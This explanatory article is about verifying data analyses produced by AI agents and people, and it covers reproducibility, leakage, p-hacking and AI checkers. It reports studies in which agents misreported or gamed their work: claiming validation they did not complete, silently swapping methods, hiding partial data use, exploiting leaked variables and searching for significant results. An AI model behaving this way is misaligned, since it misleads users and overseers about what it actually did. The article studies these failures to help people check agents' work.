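The regression for the other section gave three negative weights, which made no sense. But the formula from the first section reproduced 36 of the 49 final grades exactly. The other 13 grades differed from the formula's results by whole numbers (−20, −10, −6, +4 or +10), which suggested that someone had typed them in by hand.

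Twelve of the 13 changes favoured the article's claim that students who chose to spread out their deadlines did better than those who didn't. With the recalculated grades, that finding disappeared. Students who had spread out their own deadlines averaged 84.91, significantly below the 88.76 average of those with imposed deadlines.

The section's average was 85.76 with either set of grades, so comparing averages would not have revealed the changes. An outlier test on the reported relationship would probably also have missed them, since nearly all the changes strengthened that relationship. The regression found the changes because it compared each final grade with that student's other grades and did not depend on the hypothesis.

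An earlier version of the article provided independent support. It reported t(95) = 2.92 for the difference between the two sections, where the published article has t(97) = 3.03. The recalculated grades give the earlier result, and the spreadsheet's grades give the published one. The earlier version also didn't contain the finding about students who spread out their deadlines. Reviewers had asked for the extra analysis between the two versions.

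Simonsohn and colleagues conclude that someone altered the grades deliberately. Wertenbroch told them he had never had access to the data and had asked the journal to retract the article. Ariely wrote publicly that the surviving records and his memory were not enough to answer the questions raised.

A checker can use the same method on an agent's analysis dataset, which usually contains totals, averages and rates that the agent calculated from other columns. At the clinic, each patient's weekly physiotherapy hours should equal their total session time divided by the number of weeks. Any row that breaks this rule is worth checking, whether it strengthens or weakens the result. The rule can't be used to detect errors in the session times themselves, because the weekly hours are calculated from them.

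## Why can a wrong result reproduce exactly?

Suppose a second worker analyzes the clinic's files with new code and also gets 0.42. Two unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same number, so a slip in just one of the scripts is now very unlikely. But the match is no evidence against an error that affects both analyses. Its value as evidence depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{claim is right})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{claim is wrong})}$$

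If a clerk swapped two patients' scores before either worker opened the file, both workers get the same wrong number. Their results are about as likely to match with the swap as without it, so a match doesn't help the checker detect the swap.

| Why the numbers match | How it could happen at the clinic | Check that would break the match |
|---|---|---|
| Shared input | Both workers use the file with the swap | Compare rows with the paper forms |
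| Shared judgement | Both assume that high scores mean good mobility | Look up the coding, or use a fixed rule |
| Contamination | The second worker has seen 0.42, or the script contains it | Change the data and see whether the result follows |
| Omission | Both leave out the second branch | Account for every record in the source |
| Flawed design | A predictor was recorded after the outcome | Check the dates, then test on new patients |
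| Selection | 0.42 is the best of 20 results | Read the log, or run the agent again on other samples |
| Interpretation | The result follows from how a variable is defined | Run random numbers through the analysis |

### The same file or the same misreading

New code can't repair a faulty file, and it may lose the same information as the old code. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) gave AI agents 70 workplace questions about workbooks and data files. In some workbooks, strikethrough or a fill colour marks records that need different treatment. Loading a workbook into a data frame, the table format that most Python analyses use, keeps the values but drops the formatting. Two workers who both load the data this way will treat the marked records like any others, while someone who opens the workbook itself will see the marks.

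Two runs of the same model can also make the same error of judgement, and giving the model different roles doesn't necessarily help. In *CONFIRM*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge brain-imaging claims as a biostatistician, a clinical neuroscientist and a methodology expert. The panel accepted a claim only if all three roles supported it, yet it accepted 23% of 150 deliberately flawed claims.

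Most of these mistakes involved site confounding, where the groups being compared come mostly from different scanning sites, so a difference between scanners can look like a difference between patients. The language-model judges accepted at least 79% of the 42 claims with this flaw, although their evidence included the link between site and group. If three reviewers each missed half of such flaws independently, all three would miss a given flaw only one time in eight. A fixed rule in code rejected all 42 claims by testing whether site was related to group but missing from the statistical model.

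### Answers that don't come from the data

A model can also return the right number without computing it, because it memorized a published result or because the script contains the answer. Keeping the report from the second worker, as Kohler and colleagues did, can't remove what the model learned in training.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test item in which the agent had to find the option with the highest value of a statistic in a file of gene activity. The agent correctly chose the gene PECAM1 in all 16 runs. The researchers then edited the file so that a different option had the highest value, and the agent switched to it in only 5 of them. When they edited the file to make the statistic impossible to compute for PECAM1, the agent reported in only three runs that the question couldn't be answered from the data. For most runs, the correct answer on the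 original file was therefore no evidence that the agent had used the data.

A checker can do something similar with a regression. If x is a patient's weekly hours and y the mobility score, adding δ points to the score for every hour raises the slope by exactly δ:

$$y_i'=y_i+\delta x_i\quad\Rightarrow\quad b'=b+\delta$$

If the checker adds half a point per hour to the outcome, the slope should rise from 0.42 to 0.92. The standard error should stay the same because the residuals don't change. A script with the number hard-coded will still print 0.42. Making the change in the original follow-up file also tests the merge. If the agent's join randomly mismatches 10% of the patients, the slope will rise by only about 0.45.

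*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) applies this idea to a dataset about a job-training programme. The programme's effect on earnings, $1,794, is famous enough that a model could have memorized it. The researchers disguised the data and shifted the true effect by known amounts. The agent's estimates moved by about 80 cents for each dollar the true effect shifted and almost never landed close to $1,794, so the agent wasn't reciting the published figure. Even so, only the version with the most built-in guidance was reasonably accurate.

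In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated particle-physics experiments, an agent develops its analysis on one public dataset. The researchers then freeze the code and run it on many hidden datasets with different true values. An agent will fail if it always reports the known mass of the Higgs boson, 125 GeV, or if its analysis works only on the public dataset. Using many datasets also separates sound analyses from lucky guesses.

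### Right rows, missing rows

An answer can be incomplete even if everything in it is correct. In one of Garre and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to find the codes that a clinical database uses for housebound patients. It listed three codes with the right values but missed five others in the same file. In another task, Muse Spark 1.3 found six of the nine tenancies that a property manager had asked about. The other three were on a separate tab, where a filter hid one of them. Recall was only 3/8 and 6/9, but precision was 100% in both cases, so a checker who confirms only the returned rows will find nothing wrong.

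More than half of the 70 tasks therefore require the agent to find every member of a set and nothing else. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. The best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, though missing items were not the only cause of failure.

To find omissions, the checker has to start from the source and work towards the result. At the clinic, this means accounting for all 66 patients, including the six who are not in the analysis. Garre and colleagues point out that a few lines of Python can list every tab, comment, filter and embedded image in a workbook.

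### Flaws in the design

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage as developing a model with information that wouldn't be available for the real prediction. Suppose the clinic wants to predict mobility when treatment begins, and the agent includes a column showing who later needed a walking aid. The predictions will look excellent, and anyone who re-runs the code will get the same score.

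Other forms of leakage are harder to notice. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) gives the example of filling gaps in a table before setting aside the test records, which lets the test values influence the training data. An analyst may also use the test records' outcomes to choose variables, or leave copies of test records in the training data.

An agent can use leaked information without intending to, because that information raises the score the agent is trying to maximize. *LeakBench* (2026) reports that the clinical modelling agents with the highest apparent scores failed its audit. On data from 430,731 hospital admissions, agents chose variables such as late laboratory results and length of stay, which nobody knows at admission. In one comparison, the score, which measures how well a model picks out the positive cases, was 0.28 with leakage and 0.14 without it.

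Lee and colleagues report that 23 of the 135 submissions in the benchmark of unpublished research problems used held-out data during development. A checker can look for this in the logs and find out when each variable was recorded. A stronger test is to run the finished model on patients whose data the agent never had. *Model validation in machine learning* describes a rise in test scores from version to version, without a matching gain on independent data, as a sign that the analyst has been tuning to the test set. It recommends locking the test set away and committing to decisions in advance.

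Agents also change experiments that are difficult to run. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 attempts to reproduce machine-learning research and found problems of this kind in 17. In 16 the agent stopped early but claimed to have completed the validation, in six it silently changed the set-up, and in five it left out the core method. One agent was supposed to build a system that retrieves documents and generates answers from them. When the generator failed to compile, the agent replaced it with a simple text lookup, which achieved the expected scores without any training. Comparing scores would have confirmed this result, because the substitution was visible only in the code.

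Yu and colleagues' auditing software checks the numbers, the logic of the experiment and the structure of the code. The average quality score, 44.2 with all checks on, fell by 0.7 points when they switched off the number check and by 5.5 when they switched off the logic check. The researchers designed the score, so the sizes of these drops depend on their choices, but a larger drop without the logic check makes sense if agents can reach plausible numbers by shortcuts.

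Readers of the finished paper may have no way of noticing the problem. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two automated research systems an invented classification task that no model could have seen in training. Both systems sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or generated their own, without mentioning it in the paper, though neither trained on the test data. The researchers then had a language model look for methodological flaws. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

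### The best of many analyses

Luo and colleagues also found that both systems used test results to decide which experiments to report, even when the training or validation results were weak. Re-running the reported experiment will reproduce its score but won't show how many others the system rejected.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often AI agents report false findings. They gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a single analysis chosen in advance would find one 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88%. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests, but the correction didn't solve the problem because they had also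 used the data to choose which tests to count.

The researchers' correction relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They replay the agent on many subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They also run the chosen analysis on each subsample to see where it looks at least as favourable as it originally did. The selection multiplier is

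$$\lambda=\frac{P(\text{agent chooses the analysis}\mid\text{it looks favourable})}{P(\text{agent chooses the analysis})}$$

If there is no true effect, an analysis fixed in advance gives a p-value of p or lower with probability p. By Bayes' rule, the probability of such a p-value, given that the agent chose the analysis, is

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\lambda p$$

Suppose the clinic's agent tests 20 unrelated outcomes and always reports the one with the smallest p-value. It reports any given outcome 5% of the time overall, but about 70% of the time when that outcome's p-value is 0.04 or lower. Dividing 70% by 5% gives a multiplier of about 14, so the reported 0.04 becomes 0.56, which is also the chance that the smallest of 20 such p-values would be 0.04 or lower.

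In the simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. On data from a famous study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still had a multiplier of 2.42, which would raise a p-value of 0.04 to 0.10. The method requires many runs and an agent that chooses analyses in a stable way. It also assumes that the user wrote the instructions without looking at the results, so it can't correct for a user who keeps asking for a better p-value.

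Users may well use agents to search for significant results. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, as evidence that people need guardrails to stop them from doing this.

### Right number, wrong meaning

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* describes a system whose reviewer is built on a different company's model and re-runs each study from its records. In all five evaluated runs, the reviewer recomputed the first draft's results and found problems of interpretation that the agent then fixed. During development, the leading objection was most often that the main result followed from definitions or from how the data were produced.

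For example, the clinic's agent might report that patients with the lowest initial mobility improved the most, with a correlation of −0.71 between initial score and improvement. Let B be the initial score and A the later one. If the two are unrelated and both have standard deviation σ, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(B,\,A-B)=\frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma\cdot\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\approx-0.71$$

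The correlation between initial score and improvement arises because improvement is calculated by subtracting the initial score from the final score. Every re-implementation will return −0.71, but replacing both sets of scores with random numbers would give about the same result. The checker should therefore run random scores through the whole analysis and see whether the correlation remains.

### Running the agent on shuffled data

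Rewolinski and colleagues apply a similar test to the agent itself, to find out whether it would also have answered "yes" if the data contained no relationship. For a yes-or-no question about a dataset, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make a second version of the dataset by shuffling every column separately, which destroys all relationships between the columns.
2. Prepare five changes that shouldn't affect the answer. Two of them tell the agent to expect a "yes" or a "no". The others add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with generic ones, or assign the names to the wrong columns.
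3. Run the agent 20 times with each change on both versions of the data. Each run gives a score from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"), so there are 100 scores for the real data and 100 for the shuffled data.

The Yes check tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The program draws 10,000 random samples with replacement from the 100 scores, and the check passes if fewer than about 5% of these samples average 50 or less.

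The Overlap check compares the two sets of scores. If f_real and f_shuffled are their smoothed distributions,

$$\text{overlap}=\int\min\bigl(f_{\text{real}}(x),\,f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

An overlap of 1 means the agent gives the same answers with and without a relationship in the data, and 0 means the answers are completely different. The check passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets. Five passed both checks, five failed both, and one, about California schools, passed only the Yes check. The schools dataset's average score of 55.8 was slightly higher than the 53.5 for a mortgage dataset that passed both checks. But the overlap was 0.28 for the schools and 0.10 for the mortgages, so the agent's "yes" about the schools was harder to distinguish from its answers on shuffled data.

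The checks thus failed to support a positive conclusion for 6 of the 11 datasets. The agent's average answer was "no" for five of those six, so it wasn't usually wrong. But users normally run the agent only once, which is risky because at least one run produced a "yes" for each of the 11 datasets. When the agent found strong relationships in shuffled data, it had either misinterpreted statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the lowest p-value.

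Some of the settings are debatable. Assigning names to the wrong columns is less harmless than the other changes, because an analyst who trusts the names will study the wrong variable. The results also depend on the comparison. When the researchers replaced the shuffled data with data containing a weak relationship that explained 1% of the variation, the mortgage dataset and one about football no longer passed. The agent tended to answer "yes" even to the weak relationship.

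The full procedure takes 200 runs per question. Most datasets reached a stable classification within five runs on the real data, but the three most ambiguous ones needed far more. An agent can also pass both checks when the data are flawed. If the clinic's missing-value codes create a correlation, shuffling destroys it just as it would destroy a real one.

### Freezing the plan before the results

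Wei and colleagues' system, CONFIRM, does not let the language model decide what to report. The model turns the research question into a plan that states the outcome, the expected direction, the control variables, the datasets and the number of tests. The software locks the plan and computes its hash before anyone reads the outcome data. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and applies five requirements, which the researchers call gates. The last column shows how the gates might apply to the clinic.

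| Gate | Requirement | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Search history | The result stays significant after correction for every test tried | With 20 outcomes, p must be at most 0.0025, so 0.04 fails |
| Measured confounds | The model includes every recorded site, scanner or software difference that is related to the predictor | Fails if one branch gives more physiotherapy and the model omits the branch |
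| Power | The study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect (0.3 standard deviations) | Two groups of 30 patients have a chance of about 21% |
| Stability | At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree | Depends on the alternatives listed in the plan |
| Replication | Each further dataset shows the effect again, with the same sign and p below 0.05 | Fails without a second dataset |

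For the first gate, the software doesn't rely on the number of tests that the agent declared. It uses the largest of three counts:

$$M=\max\{M_{\text{declared}},\,M_{\text{logged}},\,M_{\text{run}}\}$$

These are the tests declared in the plan, recorded in the agent's history and actually run by the code. For a claim about a single measure, the p-value must be at most 0.05/M. An agent that declares one test after trying 20 will therefore fail if the log is complete.

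Users choose one of three standards before they see the results. Screen applies only the first two gates, Replicate adds replication, and Full requires all five. No standard accepted more than 3% of the 150 deliberately flawed claims, and Full accepted none. The four comparison methods, including the GPT-5.5 panel, accepted between 23% and 38%.

This comparison favours CONFIRM, because the researchers planted the kinds of flaw that its gates check for. Claims labelled using published research are a harder test. Full accepted only 2 of the 19 claims that the literature doesn't support, but it withheld 30 of the 51 that it does. Of those 30, 26 failed to replicate in the second dataset. Some may be published findings that are false, and others may be real effects that the second dataset was too small to detect.

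When CONFIRM ran on its own, it withheld 74% of 289 claims. The researchers then tested the claims on data they had kept back. Only 25% of the accepted claims passed all five gates again, compared with 3% of the withheld ones. On the replication gate alone, the figures were 63% and 15%. A claim that passes once is therefore more likely to pass again, but it may well fail.

A withheld claim can still be true. CONFIRM rejected the claim that healthy older people have larger brain ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain) because the model left out the version of the software used to process the scans, which was related to age. GPT-5.5 proposed two valid revisions that added the software version, and both passed every gate and held up in the data kept back.

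Freezing the plan doesn't protect against errors in the data. A swap between two patients in the clinic's file could pass the first four gates. The replication gate would be more likely to expose it, because a separate dataset wouldn't contain the same swap.

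## Why can a sound result fail to reproduce?

Suppose the clinic's files contain no errors and the agent has correctly computed b = 0.42 with p = 0.04, but a second worker analyzes the same files and gets b = 0.39 with p = 0.07. The mismatch doesn't show that the report is wrong. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* gives several reasons a correct finding may fail to reproduce: incomplete documentation, mistakes by the person checking, different computing environments, and ambiguous descriptions of how the original analyst prepared or analyzed the data.

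Sometimes the two workers meant to do the same thing but used different files or software settings, and their results will match once someone aligns these. Other differences come from judgement. One worker may leave out patients who attended only one session while the other keeps them. Each may have a good reason, and no change of software will make their results agree.

### Data versions, random numbers and software defaults

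The clinic may have corrected its files between the two analyses, or the second worker may be missing a file and have only one branch's patients. Comparing hashes and row counts usually reveals either problem.

Random numbers are a less obvious cause. Suppose the agent gets its p-value by shuffling the mobility scores 1,000 times and counting how often chance produces a slope at least as steep. If endless shuffling would give p = 0.04, the result of 1,000 shuffles varies around that value with a standard deviation of

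$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.04\times 0.96}{1000}}\approx 0.006$$

where B is the number of shuffles. About 95% of runs will give a p-value between 0.028 and 0.052, and roughly one in 20 will give one above 0.05. With 100,000 shuffles the standard deviation falls to 0.0006. Setting the same seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes the result repeat exactly, but only in compatible software. R changed its `sample` function in version 3.6.0, so the same seed can select different rows in older and newer versions.

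Programs also treat missing values differently. If one of a patient's sessions has no recorded length, R's `sum` function returns a missing total by default, and the regression then drops that patient. Python's pandas library skips the missing session and adds up the rest. With the same instruction, "add up each patient's hours", the regression therefore includes 59 patients in R and 60 in Python, where one patient's total is too low.

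A default can even change the p-value without affecting the coefficient. R's usual regression function, `lm`, assumes that the mobility scores scatter equally widely around the line whatever the number of hours. The function `lm_robust`, from the estimatr package, drops this assumption by default. Without the small-sample correction that `lm_robust` adds, the two standard errors are

$$SE_{\text{ordinary}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum e_i^2}{(n-2)\,S_{xx}}},\qquad SE_{\text{robust}}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2e_i^2}}{S_{xx}}$$

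The robust standard error gives more weight to the residuals of patients whose hours are far from average. If those patients' scores scatter more widely than the others', the standard error might rise from 0.20 to 0.22. The coefficient is still 0.42, but t falls from 2.10 to 1.91 and p rises from 0.04 to 0.06. A checker who looks only at whether p is below 0.05 will report a failure, even though the coefficients match.

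The choice of distribution can also change the p-value. When a user requests robust standard errors, Python's statsmodels library calculates the p-value from the normal distribution by default, not the t distribution. This makes little difference with 60 patients, but with 12, t = 2.10 gives p = 0.036 from the normal distribution and 0.062 from the t distribution.

Rounding causes the smallest gaps, but it can still make an exact comparison fail. Excel rounds 0.125 to 0.13, while Python gives 0.12 because it rounds ties to the even digit.

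### Why raw data are harder to work from

Whether a result reproduces can depend on whether the check starts from the raw data or the final analysis dataset. For a project by the Institute for Replication, which organizes checks of published research, and the journal *Psychological Science*, 67 independent teams wrote reports on 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report that 58.2% were fully reproducible from the final analysis dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. The share that teams could not reproduce at all was 9.0% from the final dataset and 37.3% from the raw data.

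One reason is that researchers share the last steps of their work more often than the first. A complete analysis dataset was available in 74.6% of cases, but complete raw data in only 46.3%, and cleaning scripts were also shared less often.

The percentages match counts out of the 67 reports, so it is possible to estimate how much the missing data matter. Assuming that a full reproduction requires complete data, 39 of the 50 reports with a complete analysis dataset were fully reproduced (78%), compared with 19 of the 31 with complete raw data (61%). On that assumption, missing raw data explain more than half of the gap between 39 and 19 full reproductions. The rest comes from the extra work of cleaning the data, applying exclusions, constructing variables and building the final sample, often without the original scripts.

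Clear documentation seems to help. When the README file, which explains how to use the data and code, was clear, 14 of 16 cases were fully reproducible from the analysis dataset, compared with about half when it was unclear or missing. Brodeur and colleagues caution that the groups are small and that researchers who write clear instructions may also write better code. Some teams also found files that appeared to have changed after publication, so they couldn't tell whether a discrepancy was there originally.

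Some of these failures involved real errors. Teams found a coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63% of cases. Most of those cases had only minor problems, but about a quarter of all cases (17 of 67) had at least one problem that could have affected an estimate, its significance or its interpretation.

A sound result can fail to reproduce when only its authors know some of the necessary details. In an older study, Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues checked 25 articles that the same journal published in 2014 and 2015. They could reproduce the target values of nine without help and of another six only after contacting the authors.

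In one case, the missing information was in the original code. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, tested whether two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, could reproduce 72 coefficients, reported as odds ratios, from a 2014 paper on immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both agents matched the published estimates exactly in every run. With the regression specification but no code, Claude Code matched 17% of the odds ratios and Codex matched 58%, though both agreed with the 2014 paper on sign and significance more than 90% of the time.

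The researchers traced the varying sample sizes to four undocumented choices. For example, the paper doesn't explain how its authors handled the income code 999,996, which means "no answer", or how they sorted the education codes, which differed between the 1996 and 2006 survey waves, into three levels. Guesses about these choices differed between runs and changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. Kohler and colleagues likewise attributed most differences in their reproductions to incomplete or contradictory descriptions and to agents' mistakes.

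The paper also contains a typographical error. One coefficient has two stars for significance, although its z-score of 2.458 corresponds to only one under the paper's legend. Any correct reproduction will differ from that entry.

### How often do human researchers' results reproduce?

The study of 110 economics and political science articles mentioned at the beginning offers a human baseline. Its *Nature* version, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), describes the conditions behind the 85% reproducibility rate. The checkers repaired broken file paths and installed missing packages without counting these as failures. Nearly all the articles came with cleaned data, but only about 30% included the raw data and the cleaning code. The 85% is therefore more comparable to the 58.2% for psychology than to the 28.4%. The journals also enforced data-sharing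 rules, and most had an editor who checked the code, so the researchers warn that their rate may be an optimistic upper bound.

Even in this favourable sample, about 25% of the studies had coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing packages, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2024).

Overall, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant under other reasonable choices, but the share depended on what the checkers changed. It was 78% when they changed the control variables, 64% when they changed the sample, and 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome. The median reanalysis still gave 99% of the published effect size, and about 7% of reanalyses reversed the direction. Losing significance in one alternative analysis is therefore common and only weak evidence of a mistake in the original.

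The success rate also depends on the tolerance. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* covers 143 datasets from a sample of 600 papers. It rates 53.6% of the papers as precisely reproducible and 73.5% as at least approximately reproducible, meaning within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original p-value. The p-value condition is generous, since it would accept p = 0.08 as a reproduction of the clinic's 0.04.

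### When agents make different choices

Several research groups have given many agents the same data and question to see how far their results diverge. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each worked alone on ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and tested whether six features of the market had changed. The table gives the range that contains the middle half of the estimates.

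| Feature | Middle half of estimates (% change per year) |
|---|---|
| Quoted gap between buying and selling prices | −6.63 to −6.21 |
| Price swings within a day | 3.00 to 3.54 |
| Traders' profit from that gap | 2.33 to 7.61 |
| Market efficiency | −0.74 to 1.70 |
| Effect of trades on the price | −13.23 to −2.89 |
| Trading volume | −4.60 to 6.09 |

The instructions defined the quoted gap precisely, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed. But the instructions didn't define trading volume, so 90 agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%.

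A fund's trading volume can fall when measured in shares and rise when measured in dollars. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by the price, so the growth rates of shares and price roughly add up. If the number of shares fell by 4.6% a year and the price rose by about 10.7%, dollar volume would grow by about 6.1%. The fund's price did rise by close to 10.7% a year over the decade. It would be a mistake to report that "trading volume rose" without saying how the agent measured it.

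The agents' choice of measure also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which tests whether one price change predicts the next. All the Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare price swings over shorter and longer periods. A checker who runs only one model may therefore mistake that model's usual choice for a wider consensus on the method.

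Written feedback from other agents did not reduce the spread in the agents' results. For the measures on which the agents converged, showing them five highly rated papers reduced the spread by 80% to 99% among agents using the same kind of measure. Many agents copied the papers' approach, and 62 of the 87 that had used autocorrelation switched to variance ratios. Agreement reached this way is much weaker evidence than agreement between agents that never saw each other's work.

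In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested whether instructions could steer the conclusions. They ran four language models 4,946 times on three questions, including whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. They fixed the quantity to estimate, so one run could not measure dollars while another measured shares, but they let the agent choose how to clean the data, which control variables to include and which statistical model to use. Their instructions ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for significant results.

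A separate AI auditor approved 3,303 of the runs (67%), but the approved runs still disagreed. Their estimates of the link between watching television news and how closely people's policy views match their ideology ranged from negative to positive. Across the three questions, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging instructions than under the most sceptical ones.

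Some of this spread comes from bad analyses. The auditor rejected 23% of runs with neutral instructions and 57% of those with the most encouraging ones. But the runs it accepted still disagreed. The auditor was itself a language model and may have approved some flawed runs or rejected some sound ones, so it is uncertain which differences came from error and which from judgement.

Alizadeh and colleagues also gave Claude Code and Codex the more open task of testing whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent completed 20 separate runs. The researchers compared the results with those of 20 human teams, drawn at random from 73 that had analyzed the same data. On average, 23% of the estimates in a Codex run were significantly negative and 16% significantly positive, similar to the human teams' 22% and 19%. Claude Code fitted about three times as many models as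 Codex. Its estimates were significantly negative 19% of the time and significantly positive 4% of the time.

The overall conclusions varied less than the individual estimates. Only two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs supported the hypothesis. The researchers then told the agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that best fitted the hypothesis. After that, Codex supported it in five runs and Claude Code in 18. Yet the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from about 19% to 26%. Most of the change in Claude Code's conclusions therefore came from how it interpreted its results, and a checker who compared only the coefficients could easily have missed it.

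### Telling an alternative from an error

A different result is a legitimate alternative if the analyst can justify the choice behind it without mentioning the result, and if that choice contradicts neither the data's documentation nor the report. The table shows how this test applies to differences that might arise at the clinic.

| Difference between the two analyses | Assessment |
|---|---|
| One treats the code 99 as a mobility score | Error: the clinic uses 99 for "not measured" |
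| One counts three copies of a record as three patients | Error: the copies add no information |
| One leaves out patients who attended only once | Alternative, unless the report claims to include everyone |
| One uses robust standard errors | Alternative: the checker should give both p-values |
| One measures time in minutes, the other in hours | Same result in different units |
| One uses the final mobility score, the other the improvement | Different question: the claim must specify which |

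In the third row, leaving out those patients may be reasonable. But if the report describes all 60 patients and the code analyzed 52, the claim is wrong as written, even if both samples are defensible.

To apply the test, the checker changes one choice at a time and notes how much the result changes. Suppose leaving out the patients who attended once changes b from 0.42 to 0.39, and then switching to robust standard errors raises p to 0.07. The two workers agree fairly closely about the size of the effect but disagree about whether the evidence passes a threshold. The checker should report that whether it passes depends on two reasonable choices.

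It also matters whether an agent already expected a particular answer when it chose its rule for declaring support. In one of Alizadeh and colleagues' Claude Code runs, the agent's plan required four of six outcomes to be significant, along with three of ten further checks. In a matching run, the researchers had told the agent that it believed the hypothesis. Its plan then required only a significant combined score and four outcomes pointing in the same direction, and it declared support at p = 0.050. The easier rule may be defensible on its own, but an agent that adopts it because it expects a particular answer makes that answer more likely, so the checker should also test the result against the stricter rule.

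### Wrong values, apparently the same finding

A paper's exact values can fail to reproduce while its main finding appears to survive, as happened with a study of chatbots. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that talking to an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect was still present two months later. The paper appeared in *Science* and won a major prize.

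By June 2026 the journal had issued an expression of concern, a warning to readers that it is examining a possible problem. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that problems with the public dataset made some published values hard to reproduce. The authors investigated and found that the paper and the analysis code applied the participant screening rules inconsistently, and that a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public data.

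Both faults are errors, not differences of judgement. The paper and the code should have used the same screening rule, whichever rule was better, and the file should not have contained the extra rows. But failing to reproduce a value from that file would not have shown that the chatbot had no effect.

The authors rebuilt the analysis from the raw data and report that the new results match the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating the corrected analysis when it published the notice, and no correction or retraction appears to have followed by early December 2026. The reassurance about the original data therefore still comes from the authors.

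The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had obtained the flagged paper's results in two separate experiments. Those experiments make it more likely that conversations with chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories, but they can't establish which participants belonged in the original analysis or what its exact values should have been.

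## How reliable are AI systems as checkers?

Few users will check an agent's report by hand if another AI system can do it. How far they can trust that system depends on its recall and precision. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds, and precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. Users need to know both, because a checker can have perfect recall by flagging every sentence, which saves users no work, or perfect precision by flagging one obvious error and missing the rest.

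### Human and AI-led teams in 2024

A randomized experiment shows that AI checkers were poor two years ago. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team received a published social-science article with its data and code, and had up to seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks. The organizers had already found errors in some of the articles but had not made them public.

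Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. A third group, the AI-led teams, had to do everything through ChatGPT, and the organizers asked them not to look at the article, the code or the data themselves.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
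| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

An error counted as major if it could, in theory, affect the claim being tested. The 35 AI-led teams found about eight major errors between them, while the 33 human-only teams found about 56.

The AI-led teams' main weakness was low recall: they found a significantly smaller share of the known errors than either of the other groups. The researchers saw no evidence that the AI-led teams raised more false alarms, but this offers limited reassurance because many of them reported no errors at all and so couldn't have raised any.

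More surprisingly, the AI-assisted teams, who were free to ignore ChatGPT, found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without it (p = 0.006). The experiment doesn't establish why they found fewer. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work but that subtle errors still required human expertise.

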